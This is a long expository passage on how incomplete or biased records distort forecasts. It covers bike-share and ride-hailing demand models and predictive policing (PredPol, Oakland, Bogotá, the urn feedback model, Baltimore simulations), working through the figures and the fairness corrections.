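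Sensor coverage depends partly on who chooses the sites. In Baltimore, *Unified calibration and spatial mapping of fine particulate matter data* (2024) compared PurpleAir, a brand of sensor sold to the public, with SEARCH, a research network. The median home price around the PurpleAir sensors was $53,500 higher, and the range of prices was narrower. Publicly planned networks can also leave gaps. *The sensor desert quandary* calls these gaps "sensor deserts" and traces them in Newcastle's Urban Observatory and Chicago's Array of Things.

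### Suppressed demand and Manhattan's bike stations

A trip log can be complete and still be a bad record of what people need. Suppressed demand leaves no trace in it:

recorded trips = wanted trips × share that the service could meet

Zhao and Luo report that Manhattan's bike-sharing system has 22.8 stations per 10,000 residents in neighbourhoods with incomes above $160,000, and 6.3 in those below $55,000. This gap could affect the share of wanted trips that are recorded. Suppose residents of both want 500 bike trips a day per 10,000 people, and that a station is close enough for 90% of those trips in the rich neighbourhoods and 40% in the poor ones. The system will record 450 trips per 10,000 people in the rich neighbourhoods and 200 in the poor ones. Planners who use a perfect forecast of recorded trips to measure demand will conclude that it is more than twice as high in the rich neighbourhoods.

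Dividing trips by the number of stations reverses the order, giving about 20 trips per station in the rich neighbourhoods and 32 in the poor ones. This is a useful warning sign for a planner, but it doesn't measure how many trips people want to take either, since a station may be busy just because there are no others nearby.

The 90% and 40% are invented, and a city does not know the real figures. Ridership could also be low because of the price, because people lack the phone or bank card the system requires, or because they don't want to cycle. The number of stations per resident partly reflects jobs, because new stations have gone mainly to downtown and midtown, where offices bring in many riders who live elsewhere.

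A model that forecasts demand at a proposed bike station has no past trips there to learn from. Zhao and Luo point out that it must rely on the surroundings, such as shops, road links and nearby taxi traffic, and on past demand at existing stations in similar places. Areas that already have good transport and many amenities get higher forecasts than areas without them, even if residents of both would use the bikes equally.

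### Ride-hailing forecasts in Chicago

Chicago's ride-hailing data have the same limit, since they record completed trips but not people who opened the app and gave up. Zheng and colleagues treated completed trips as demand, so the errors they found are errors in predicting those trips. The models could fall further short of the number of trips people wanted.

Their 2023 study used trips from November 2018 to December 2019. They trained the models on the first 265 days, used the next 29 to choose settings, and tested on the last 124. The table gives the mean absolute error in trips per hour for six of the eight methods they compared. Their own model is the socially aware network, or SA-Net.

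| Method | Majority-Black squares | Other squares |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past values for the same hour and weekday | 1.55 | 12.61 |
| Average of the last six such values | 1.41 | 12.60 |
| ARIMA | 1.36 | 11.31 |
| Neural network without neighbouring squares | 2.08 | 13.62 |
| Standard network with neighbouring squares | 1.81 | 9.61 |
| SA-Net | 1.69 | 9.56 |

The simple methods may have beaten the neural networks in majority-Black squares because a network fits all the squares together, so busy squares dominate the fit, whereas a simple average for a quiet square depends only on that square. Using data from neighbouring squares does not explain the networks' worse results, because the network that ignored neighbouring squares did worse than the one that used them.

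The methods also used different inputs. The averages and ARIMA used data from the same hour on earlier days or weeks, while the networks used data from the previous six hours. In a square with a handful of trips, the last six hours are mostly noise, and last Monday's count may be a better guide to this Monday's. A network that also received those older values might have closed some of the gap, so the comparison does not separate the effect of deep learning from the effect of the inputs.

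SA-Net changes how the network borrows from neighbours. It combines 13 census variables, including income, race, age and car ownership, into a single score for each square. It then multiplies the usual weight on a neighbouring square by:

similarity = e^(−(difference between the two scores)² ÷ 2)

A neighbour with the same score keeps its full weight, one whose score differs by 1 keeps 61%, and one whose score differs by 2 keeps only 14%. The forecast for a quiet residential square next to a business district therefore relies less on the business district's data. SA-Net's error was lower than the standard network's by 0.12 trips an hour in majority-Black squares and by 0.05 elsewhere. The method assumes that socially similar neighbours have similar demand. If a whole area has few trips because few drivers go there, similar neighbours will also have low counts, which will reinforce SA-Net's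 low forecasts.

The standard network under-predicted trips in majority-Black squares by 35% on average and over-predicted trips in the other squares by 1%. Its absolute error was still less than a fifth as large in majority-Black squares as elsewhere, because those squares had far fewer trips. Absolute errors alone therefore make majority-Black squares look well served.

Some of this under-prediction probably came from the training objective. Zheng and colleagues trained the networks to reduce squared errors plus ten times the squared percentage errors. Suppose a quiet square has one trip in half of its hours and three in the other half. The average is 2, but the forecast that minimises the squared percentage error is 1.2, because the same error is a larger percentage of one trip than of three. This hardly affects busy squares, whose counts vary less relative to their average.

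The study gives signed errors only for the standard network and SA-Net. The simple averages were more accurate in majority-Black squares, but they may have under-predicted there too.

### The fairness penalty

To reduce the gap, Zheng and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = accuracy loss + γ × | sum of (standardised Black share × percentage error) |

The sum runs over all squares and hours, and γ sets the penalty's weight. Standardising means subtracting the city's average share and dividing by the standard deviation, so squares with an above-average Black share get positive values and the others get negative ones.

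In the earlier example, the disadvantaged group made up 20% of residents in North and 80% in South, and the percentage errors were 10% and 40%. The standardised shares are −1 and +1, so the sum is −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3. If the model raises its forecast for South from 6 trips to 9, the error there falls to 10% and the penalty disappears. The penalty would also disappear if the model cut North's forecast from 90 to 60. That would help nobody, but the accuracy loss discourages it.

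The penalty uses racial data only during training. The standard network still receives no racial data when it makes a forecast.

| Model and γ | Percentage error, majority-Black squares | Percentage error, other squares | Gap (points) | Mean absolute error | Mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 0 | 35.0% | −1.1% | 36.1 | 6.358 | 42.7% |
| Standard, 5 | 20.5% | −1.3% | 21.8 | 6.356 | 40.9% |
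| Standard, 10 | 5.2% | −3.2% | 8.4 | 6.370 | 44.8% |
| SA-Net, 0 | 23.5% | −3.7% | 27.2 | 6.279 | 40.7% |
| SA-Net, 5 | 21.2% | −2.4% | 23.5 | 6.259 | 40.5% |
| SA-Net, 10 | 12.4% | 1.2% | 11.1 | 6.228 | 40.1% |

For the standard network, the strongest penalty cut the gap from 36.1 points to 8.4 while raising the mean absolute error by only 0.012 trips an hour. The mean absolute percentage error rose by about two points, probably because of quiet squares, where a small miss is a large percentage. A penalty of 5 did not raise the percentage error but left more than half of the gap. With SA-Net, both accuracy measures improved slightly as the penalty rose.

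These are averages of three training runs, and differences as small as 0.012 could be due to chance. The large fall in the gap is less likely to be.

An average gap near zero can hide errors at particular times. The penalty sums the errors before taking the absolute value, so under-prediction at one hour cancels over-prediction at another. In Chicago, for example, the standard network with the strongest penalty was about right in majority-Black squares during the morning peak but predicted too many trips after six in the evening. A company following these forecasts would have sent some cars there in the evening for riders who did not appear in the records. The study reports the absolute error after the penalty only for the whole city, so it is unclear whether hourly forecasts for majority-Black squares became more accurate or just higher.

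When Zheng and colleagues based the penalty on the share of low-income residents instead of the share of Black residents, the standard network's racial gap fell to 0.2 points, even lower than with the racial penalty. Its income gap overshot zero, going from 19.3 points to −4.4. SA-Net's racial gap fell only to 20.7 points under the same penalty. Low-income and Black residents live in many of the same parts of Chicago, so correcting for one affects the other, but the size of the effect depends on the model. All of these results come from one city before the pandemic, and nobody tested whether dispatching cars with the corrected forecasts shortened waits.

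Persistent local errors also occur outside ride-hailing and beyond networks trained on one city. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) applied a foundation model, a large forecaster trained in advance on many kinds of data, to New York's buses, subway and general travel. Its raw forecasts were repeatedly too high in some corridors and neighbourhoods and too low in others. A standard statistical correction removed part of this pattern, and the researchers' own correction removed much more.

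### Predicting the next place in Texas

Some mobility models forecast each person's movements instead of a district's total movements. *Mind the Gaps*, published in October 2025, examined a model trained on phone data from about 4.9 million people in Texas between January and April 2021. The model used the places each person had visited to list 20 they might go to next. The researchers counted a list as correct if the person went to at least one of the 20 places in the following week.

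The researchers took each user's night-time location as home and split each postal area's results between racial and ethnic groups in proportion to its census make-up:

group accuracy = Σ (area's accuracy × users in area × group's share of area) ÷ Σ (users in area × group's share of area)

Suppose two areas have 100 users each, and the model is right for 40% of users in the first and 30% in the second. If the first area is 80% white and the second is 20% white, the estimated accuracy for white users is (32 + 6) ÷ 100, or 38%. For everyone else it is (8 + 24) ÷ 100, or 32%.

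| Group | Accuracy by postal area | Accuracy by county |
|---|---|---|
| White | 39.0% | 38.3% |
| Hispanic | 35.5% | 35.9% |
| Asian | 34.6% | 35.3% |
| Black | 33.5% | 35.1% |

The gap between white and Black users was 5.5 points with postal areas and 3.2 with counties. Counties combine a wider range of neighbourhoods, which moves the estimates towards the average. Postal areas have the same effect on a smaller scale.

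The formula assumes that the model is equally accurate for every group within an area. The true gap is wider than 5.5 points if the model is less accurate for Black users than for their white neighbours, and narrower if it is more accurate for them. The formula also assumes that a panel's users are a random sample of each area's residents, but the North Carolina findings give good reason to doubt this.

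The gap may reflect where people live rather than race directly. Accuracy was generally lower in thinly populated western Texas, where there was less data. In Dallas and Houston it was often lower in the centre than in the suburbs, which the researchers attribute to the large number of places close together in a city centre. A group that lives mainly in central neighbourhoods would get worse predictions for that reason alone.

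The researchers then tested whether a company could narrow the gap by choosing more carefully whose data to collect. They worked with about 170,000 users in Tarrant County and added 1,000 users to the training data in each of ten rounds. The chance of drawing from a group depended on:

weight = [group's accuracy × (group's users so far + 1)]^(−β)

With β at 0, every user has the same chance of being selected. With β at 1, a group with 45% accuracy gets about 1.1 times the weight of an equally large group with 50% accuracy. With β at 100, the ratio is more than 30,000, so the method draws almost entirely from the group with the lowest accuracy. By the end, the four groups should have roughly equal numbers in the training data, although white and Hispanic residents far outnumber the others in Texas.

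The researchers measured disparity by adding up the accuracy gaps between all six pairs of groups. In the early rounds, disparity was 30% lower than with random sampling for a transformer model and 50% lower for the graph-based model from the statewide audit. Overall accuracy was slightly lower at first but caught up by the fourth round. After the tenth round, disparity was still about 35% lower for the graph-based model and 10% lower for the transformer.

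With the graph-based model, final accuracy rose from 46.4% to 48.1% for the Black group and from 45.0% to 47.4% for the Asian group, but fell from 52.6% to 52.3% for the white group. Most of the improvement therefore came from better predictions for the groups that had lower accuracy. The advantage shrinks as the sample grows, so the method is most useful to a company that is just starting to collect data.

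It is uncertain how much this helped actual Black and Asian residents, because the sampling needed a group label for every user and the researchers had to create the labels themselves. They sorted users into four clusters with similar movements and made the cluster sizes match the census. The movement data do not show which cluster corresponds to which group. Accuracy was highest for the white group and second-highest for the Hispanic group, as in the statewide audit, which is encouraging, but the researchers did not check the labels against users' actual race. The experiment also covers only one county.

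Choosing among phones already in a panel cannot add people the panel never included. The benefit to people of better predictions is also less clear than with ride-hailing. *Mind the Gaps* lists public health and route recommendation among the uses of these models, but also targeted advertising, and some residents may not want a company to predict accurately where they will go next week.

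## Crime: how police records become predicted hotspots

Unlike a phone's location, an offence enters a police database only after someone notices it, someone reports it to the police (unless an officer saw it), and an officer records it as a crime. Forecasts trained on the database predict the combined outcome of these steps.

### From offence to record

Most crimes missing from police records were never reported to the police. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a 2018 US victim survey in which 63% of robberies, 61% of aggravated assaults, 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and other sexual assaults were reported to the police. At that rate, if 100 people are robbed, about 63 tell the police. If officers record nine in ten of those reports as robberies, about 57 reach the database.

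Victims are more likely to call the police if they are older or female, if the attacker had a weapon, or if they were injured. Some don't report a crime because they fear the consequences, know the offender or expect the police to think it trivial. Race has a more complicated effect. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues review, victims reported 44% of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. But trust in the police can fall quickly, and reporting with it. In Milwaukee, residents reported far less crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man, especially in Black neighbourhoods.

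The police can lose or alter reports too. Some forces have discouraged victims from filing complaints to keep their serious-crime figures low, and an officer can record an offence as more or less serious than it was. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test that removed or added between 2% and 20% of a city's recorded crimes. Adding 10% was enough to change the forecasting model's settings noticeably, while removing crimes did so only when the cut was large.

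Drug possession rarely has a victim who calls the police, so most records of it begin with an officer. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) calls such incidents "discovered", as opposed to "reported". Suppose two districts each have 1,000 drug offences a month, and every patrol finds five. If one district has ten patrols and the other has two, they will record 50 and 10 offences, and the difference will reflect only the number of patrols. Burglary records depend more on who is willing to call. A heavily patrolled district whose residents distrust the police could therefore be overrepresented in the database for drug offences and underrepresented for burglaries.

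The two kinds of record can also move in opposite directions. After Freddie Gray, a young Black man, died from injuries he suffered in Baltimore police custody in 2015, officers policed less actively for about a month. Arrests fell while homicides and shootings rose sharply, so a model trained on arrests would have predicted less crime.

### The self-exciting model

PredPol, one of the largest American sellers of crime forecasts, published its method, which adapts a model of earthquakes. Just as an earthquake triggers aftershocks, a burglary makes another one nearby more likely for a while, because burglars return to places they know and gangs retaliate. Statisticians call such a model self-exciting. In the version that Ensign and colleagues set out, the expected crime rate in one grid cell at time *t* is:

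λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

- λ(*t*) is the expected number of recorded crimes per day in the cell.
- μ is the cell's background rate, which does not depend on recent events.
- *t*ᵢ is the time of past crime *i* in the cell, and the sum runs over all past crimes there.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers.
- ω sets how fast the effect fades.

Take a cell with a background rate of 0.10 crimes a day, and let θ be 0.3 and ω be 0.2 per day. The police recorded crimes there one, three and ten days ago. Each contributes 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06, multiplied by the decay:

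- one day ago: 0.06 × e^(−0.2) = 0.049
- three days ago: 0.06 × e^(−0.6) = 0.033
- ten days ago: 0.06 × e^(−2) = 0.008

The forecast is 0.10 + 0.049 + 0.033 + 0.008 = 0.19 crimes a day, nearly twice the background rate. If yesterday's victim had not called the police, the forecast would have been 0.14.

Developers estimate the background rate, μ, from the same records, so a low reporting rate lowers μ too. If only half as many victims had reported throughout the training period, the forecast would be roughly half as high on average. The formula does not include race or income, but each cell has its own background rate, which works like the district codes described earlier.

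### From a ranking to a patrol

Police use the forecast to rank the cells and patrol the top few. Concentrating on hotspots is standard practice in the United States, with or without such a model. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (Moews, 2025) cites a finding that 90.8% of American police departments do it.

As with the single repair crew and the potholes, this cut-off turns a small difference in reports into an all-or-nothing difference in patrols. Suppose ten cells have equal amounts of crime, but victims report slightly more often in the five eastern ones, so the fitted background rates are 0.44 in the east and 0.40 in the west. If the police have enough officers for only five cells, the east gets all of them. If officers were allocated in proportion to the rates, the east would get 52%.

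Recent crimes soften the result a little. With the values of θ and ω used above, a crime recorded yesterday adds 0.049, enough to lift a western cell above a quiet eastern one for a day. But eastern cells get this boost more often, because more of their crimes are recorded. Over a year, a 10% difference in records could still produce a very large difference in patrols.

### Drug crime in Oakland

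To measure how far police records depart from true incidence, researchers need crime data that does not come from the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated the number of drug users in each grid square of Oakland, California, by combining a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents built to match the census.

The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were concentrated in two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents. West Oakland and the neighbourhoods around International Boulevard had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

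Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug-crime records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across the groups. The racial gap is much smaller than the gap between areas because people of every race live both inside and outside the two clusters. Lum and Isaac also ran a simulation that assumed extra patrols would find 20% more crime in the flagged squares, and the algorithm's forecasts became increasingly concentrated there.

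PredPol objected that it does not use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests in its forecasts. The news outlet The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study did not examine any predictions the company had actually made. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study used drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check on it. The data also included reported incidents that did not lead to an arrest. This is a good defence of the study as a demonstration of how biased records affect a forecast, but it does not show what a burglary map of Oakland would have looked like.

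Another objection is that the comparison used the health survey to place drug users at home, whereas police may find them elsewhere. Lum answered that most drug use happens indoors, often in private homes, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. Street dealing could explain some of the concentration, especially if police catch buyers near the dealers, but its effect would have to be very large to account for a 200-fold gap.

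### Victim reports in Bogotá

PredPol's reply suggests that a forecast is safer if it relies on crimes reported by victims rather than those recorded by officers. Akpinar and colleagues tested this with a simulation based on Bogotá. The city's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 people on whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18% across the city's 19 urban districts, and the reporting rate ranged from 13% to 33%.

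The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes that matched each district's population and victimisation rate, then deleted crimes at random to match its reporting rate. They trained one self-exciting model on all the crimes and another on only the reported crimes, using about four years of data. For each of the next 189 days, they selected each model's 50 one-kilometre grid squares with the highest forecasts, which covered 5.7% of the city's area. They repeated the whole process 50 times.

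The model trained on every crime chose about the right number of hotspots in each district, but the model trained on reported crimes did not. In Usaquén, which has the lowest reporting rate, the second model predicted 20% of the true number of hotspots on average. In Kennedy, where reporting is more common, it predicted 126%, or about 3.3 cells too many each day.

The table shows why for four districts. The third column is the product of the first two. The last column gives the average minimum rate of true crime, in crimes per cell per day, at which a cell became a hotspot. These rates are low because the researchers shrank the population to a fortieth of its size to save computing time.

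| District | Victims per 1,000 residents | Reporting rate | Reporting victims per 1,000 residents | True crime rate needed for a hotspot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 180 | 13% | 23 | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 120 | 15% | 18 | 0.73 |
| Kennedy | 130 | 28% | 36 | 0.27 |
| Puente Aranda | 140 | 32% | 45 | 0.32 |

Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate in Bogotá but fewer reporting victims per resident than Kennedy. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model marked it as a hotspot. A simple moving average of past counts produced similar errors, so the errors came from the records rather than the self-exciting formula.

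Akpinar and colleagues also tried dividing each cell's forecast by its district's reporting rate. This brought the number of predicted hotspots in most districts close to the true number, but within a district the hotspots were often in the wrong cells. A single district-wide rate cannot show which streets had the most crimes missing from the records.

The errors did not follow income. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, while Kennedy is working-class and poor. The survey had no information on race. The simulation therefore shows that victim reports can misplace hotspots, but not that this always harms disadvantaged groups. It also assumes that people are victimised in the district where they live, and that patrols neither deter crime nor change how many people report it.

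### Neural networks and recent tests

More elaborate models are still trained on the same records. Wu (2021), in *Fair Urban Crime Prediction with Human Mobility Big Data*, trained a neural network to predict which census tracts in Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago would have a recorded crime the next day. Its inputs were two weeks of past crimes and data on people's movements between tracts. Wu tested it on the last five months of 2020 and counted the residents of wrongly marked tracts, as in the earlier hotspot table.

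For property crime, the false-positive rate was 62% higher for Black residents than for white residents in Chicago, but only 4% higher in Minneapolis. The two cities' crime records differed in a similar way. In Chicago, tracts with more Black residents had more recorded property crime (a rank correlation of 0.48), while the number of white residents had almost no correlation with it (−0.05). In Minneapolis, the correlations were 0.21 for Black residents and 0.29 for white residents. For violent crime, the correlation was positive for Black residents and negative for white residents in all four cities.

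Wu attributes much of the unfairness to bias in the crime data. The correlations cannot establish that, because they would also arise if the records were accurate and crime were more common in some tracts. Chouldechova's equation implies that unequal rates of recorded crime could produce some of the gap in false-positive rates on their own. The movement data raised the network's accuracy score by 2% to 7%, depending on the city and type of crime, but widened the racial gaps in some cases.

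*Failing on Bias Mitigation* (Bo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) predicted yearly crime rates for electoral wards in Bristol, England, using four types of model trained on data from 2016 to 2021 and tested on 2022. The best model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its mean absolute error was 3.5 crimes per 1,000 people. Errors were generally larger in wards with fewer white residents. The biggest gap in error was between wards with high and low shares of Chinese residents, at 14.5 crimes per 1,000 people for the random forest.

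Bo and colleagues then removed every race and religion column and retrained the models. With a neural network and a random split of the data, the gap for Chinese residents hardly changed, from 13.4 to 13.5. They describe the effect of removal as generally slight, but the gap for the white share of the population fell from 2.5 to 0.6, and the gap for the Caribbean share fell from 7.1 to 5.0.

These gaps are calculated without the sign of the error, so they do not show whether the models predicted too much or too little crime in minority areas. The gaps were usually largest for the groups whose population share was most closely related to the crime rate. Absolute errors can be larger in wards with more crime, so percentage errors might have shown a different pattern.

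The type of crime in the records can reverse the direction of a racial gap. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore from January 2019, using real crime records and either 40 or 400 officers. Patrols shifted over time towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol's algorithm was given only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it was given all crimes. In the all-crime simulations, eight of the ten neighbourhoods that most often received far more than their share of police, relative to crime, were white.

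The study also compared PredPol with two simpler maps of crime density. PredPol had the smallest racial gap in average police share in five of eight scenarios, so replacing it with an older hotspot map would not necessarily make patrols fairer. However, the researchers treated the recorded crimes as all the crimes that had happened, and gave every neighbourhood the same 40% reporting rate. The simulation therefore leaves out the unequal reporting that caused the errors in Bogotá.

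### High forecasts and high victimisation

A high forecast may be correct, because some districts do have more robberies and shootings, and their residents are often the victims. Ratcliffe's figures show that few of Philadelphia's shooting victims were white, so if the police there spread patrols evenly by race, they would move officers away from the people most at risk. Where victims rarely call the police, a forecast that looks high may be too low.

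The reply works best for serious violence, which police are likely to hear about. It is much weaker for drug possession, where a high count may mean only that officers searched more people. An analyst needs evidence that does not depend on the calls and patrols behind police records to tell whether an area has more victimisation or just more recording.

Homicide counts and hospital records of assault injuries can help check crime forecasts, because police record nearly all homicides and hospitals can record an assault injury even if the victim never calls the police. If a district has many of both, a high forecast for violent crime is probably right. If it has few, but police record many drug offences there and health surveys find ordinary levels of drug use, patrols are the likelier explanation for the recorded drug offences. However, homicides are too rare to be used to rank individual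 street blocks, and they reveal little about burglary.

A local victim survey covers more types of crime, but it has to be large. If Bogotá's 10,000 respondents were spread evenly over 19 districts, each district would have about 525, of whom some 65 would be victims. A reporting rate of 23% estimated from 65 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to separate the districts with the highest and lowest rates, but not to rank most of those in between.

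The survey should also ask where the crime happened. Moews notes that the Loop in central Chicago, a dense hotspot, contains much of the city's nightlife and one of North America's largest business districts. Many people robbed in such a place live elsewhere, so a survey of its residents would understate its crime. Dividing its recorded crimes by its resident population would exaggerate the danger to residents.

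Police forces can run an easier check if their database shows how each incident came to their attention. An analyst can map residents' calls and incidents found by officers separately, using the same type of offence. If a district stands out only on the map of incidents found by officers, patrols are probably the reason. If it stands out on both maps, victimisation is a more likely explanation, though a high reporting rate could still account for the calls.

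When no outside data exist, the method Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues applied in Mexico City can suggest where to look for missing crime. It compares an area's reporting profile with those of areas whose recorded crimes are otherwise similar. The researchers stress that an unusual profile is not an estimate of missing crime, since the difference could be real. If similar areas all under-reported to the same degree, none of them would stand out.

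## Feedback between forecasts, patrols and new records

A forecast that changes where people look or provide services can create a feedback loop, because it also changes the data for the next forecast. In crime forecasting, officers patrol where the forecast directs them and record some of what they see, and those records then count as evidence about crime. In bike-sharing, low ridership leads planners to build fewer stations. Most of the evidence on the policing loop comes from mathematics and computer simulation, not from police forces.

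### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues used an urn, a standard device in probability theory, to work out where such a loop leads. The city has two districts, A and B, and one patrol. The urn holds one ball for every crime on record, red for A and black for B. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
2. Send the patrol to the district of that colour. A district with 60% of the recorded crimes therefore gets 60% of the visits on average.
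3. If the officers discover a crime, add another ball of that colour. The chance that they do is the district's discovery rate.

Suppose the discovery rates are 0.5 in A and 0.4 in B. Patrols in proportion to these rates would give A 5/9 of the visits (56%). If the urn starts at that split, with 50 red balls and 40 black ones, the chance that the next visit adds a red ball is 5/9 × 0.5, or 0.278, and the chance that it adds a black one is 4/9 × 0.4, or 0.178. A therefore supplies 0.278 ÷ 0.456, or 61%, of new records, because it gets more visits and each visit is more likely to produce a record. A's share of the balls then rises above 5/9, which brings it more visits and an even larger share of the next records.

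A's share of the visits eventually approaches 100%, however small the difference in discovery rates, but this can take very long because old records stay in the urn. In this example, A's share would typically reach about 66% after 1,400 visits and 76% after 14,000. The share grows faster if the police train their model only on the latest year's records. The ratio of A's visits to B's then rises by a quarter each year, and A has 90% of the visits after nine years.

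If the discovery rates are equal, neither district's share of the records grows on average, but nothing corrects an unequal start. A district with 80% of the records gets 80% of the visits and supplies 80% of the new records. Chance discoveries early on push the share up or down, and it then settles at a level that depends on chance and the starting counts. If each district starts with one record, every long-run share is equally likely. If each starts with 50, their shares will usually settle between 40% and 60%.

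If police always patrol the district with the most records, A gets every visit from the first day and B never adds another record. If B had started with more records, it would get every visit instead, even though officers would find more crime in A if they patrolled there.

### Discounting records from heavily patrolled places

Ensign and colleagues' correction changes the records that go into the forecasting model but not the model itself. When officers discover a crime, the police add it to the training data with a probability equal to the chance that the patrol would have gone to the other district, so crimes found on more likely visits are less likely to be added.

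Suppose A's share of visits has reached 80%. Out of 1,000 visits, 800 go to A and find 400 crimes, of which 20%, or 80, enter the training data. The other 200 visits go to B and find 80 crimes, of which 80%, or 64, enter the data. The ratio of 80 to 64 is 5:4, which matches the ratio of the discovery rates. A now supplies 5/9 (about 56%) of new records, so its share of visits falls from 80% towards 5/9.

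The correction works at any starting share because the two patrol shares cancel out:

new records from A : new records from B = (A's share × 0.5 × B's share) : (B's share × 0.4 × A's share) = 5 : 4

With this correction, the model in the example learns from only 144 of the 480 crimes that officers found. The police also have to know how likely each visit was. If they always patrol the same top-ranked places, other places produce no discoveries to weight more heavily. The correction restores the ratio of discovery rates, which may differ from the ratio of actual crime. If drug dealing happens on the street in A and indoors in B, patrols will find more of it in A, and the corrected forecast will still rank A higher.

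### Reports from residents

Calls from residents weaken the loop because they add records even in a district that no patrol visits. These records need no discount because they do not depend on where the patrol went. If residents in the urn example also report an average of 0.05 crimes a day in A and 0.04 in B, A's share of visits settles at about 76% instead of climbing towards 100%. If they report ten times as many, it settles at 58%, close to the proportionate 56%.

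This works only if residents of both districts are about equally willing to call. If residents report 0.3 crimes a day in A and 0.5 in B, A's share settles at 41%, although patrols find more crime in A. The runaway feedback has stopped, but the forecast now reproduces the difference in reporting, as it did in Akpinar and colleagues' simulation of Bogotá.

*Bias in Algorithms* (2022), a report by the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights, found the same pattern in simulations of two neighbourhoods. Runaway feedback loops were less likely when residents of both were equally likely to report crime. When residents of one were more than twice as likely to report it and true crime rates were nearly equal, the neighbourhood with slightly less crime could end up with most of the patrols.

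### Learning algorithms and fixed numbers of hotspots

FRA also tested whether the choice of algorithm matters. In one simulation, the two neighbourhoods had equal crime, but one started with 20% of the patrols and the other with 80%. When the police sent patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 20 to 80, as the urn model predicts. When they used naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning method, the second neighbourhood had all the patrols after about 40 weeks.

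Naive Bayes produced a runaway feedback loop even when the two neighbourhoods started with equal crime and equal patrols. In five of ten runs, all the patrols ended up in the first neighbourhood, and in the other five they all ended up in the second. The algorithm treated random variation as a real difference, and the patrols then produced records that supported it.

A second simulation used the self-exciting model on 25 neighbourhoods and sent most patrols to the five with the highest forecasts. All 25 had the same true crime rate, but five had more crime in their past records. After a simulated year, the forecasts for those five had risen and the others had fallen. The model overestimated crime in the top five even when the past records were accurate. These results depend on FRA's assumption that a police visit makes officers five times more likely to detect a crime. The simulations also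 did not include human judgement, whereas real commanders can question a forecast.

The limited number of patrols may matter as much as the formula. Semsar and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which researchers scattered artificial crimes at random and sent police to the ten top-ranked regions. Clear hotspots appeared within 48 simulated days, but none formed when the researchers cut the link between patrols and new records.

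### The Baltimore simulation

Semsar and colleagues' simulation of Baltimore, published in February 2026, compared PredPol's algorithm with two crime-density maps, the kind of hotspot map a city might replace with a predictive model. Each map spread every past crime over the area around it and added up the results. One map used only the past month of records, while the other used records going back to January 2018, as PredPol's algorithm did.

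On the first of the 300 simulated days, 1 January 2019, the models had every recorded crime up to then. After that, they received only the crimes that simulated officers detected or residents reported. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime there, so:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.5^(number of officers)

One officer would detect half of the crimes, two would detect 75% and three would detect 87.5%. The eight scenarios covered every combination of 40 or 400 officers, all crime types or only aggravated assaults, and a reporting rate of 40% or zero. Each scenario was run 20 times.

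The researchers measured the racial gap in two ways. The first was the difference between Black and white neighbourhoods in their average share of the city's police. The second adjusted for crime by dividing each neighbourhood's share of police by its share of crime, so a neighbourhood with 2% of the police and 1% of the crime scores 2. They also used the Gini coefficient to measure inequality among all neighbourhoods, and measured accuracy as the share of all crimes that officers detected.

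On average over the 300 days, PredPol's algorithm was the most accurate in seven of the eight scenarios. It had the smallest racial gap in police share in five scenarios, and the smallest when that gap was measured relative to crime in six. The longer-history map usually had the largest racial gaps. The one-month map, which is closest to ordinary hotspot policing, had the greatest inequality among neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios and was the least accurate in six.

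PredPol's lead in accuracy had weakened by the last day, when the longer-history map was the most accurate in six scenarios. PredPol's distribution of police had also become more unequal in every scenario, as the table shows.

| Measure that worsened over the 300 days | PredPol | One-month map | Longer-history map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality among neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 scenarios | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
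| Racial gap in police share relative to crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

PredPol's gaps also changed faster than those of the other methods on most measures. The exception was the racial gap in police share, which changed fastest with the one-month map in five scenarios. Semsar and colleagues conclude that predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than hotspot maps in the short term but could become worse over a longer period. The simulation was too short to show whether that happens.

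Where the racial gap shrank, the improvement might not last. In each of these cases, one group of neighbourhoods started with more police, but patrols were shifting towards the other group. If that shift continued, the gap would close and then reopen in the opposite direction.

Patrols moved towards white neighbourhoods in most of the all-crime scenarios, but the methods differed in which neighbourhoods they over-policed. Under PredPol's algorithm, the places that most often had too many police for their level of crime included Mount Vernon and Canton, both mostly white. Under the one-month density map, only two of six such neighbourhoods were white, and under the longer-history map, only one of four. All three methods over-policed Sandtown-Winchester, a Black neighbourhood. Black neighbourhoods also still received more police on average in most simulations.

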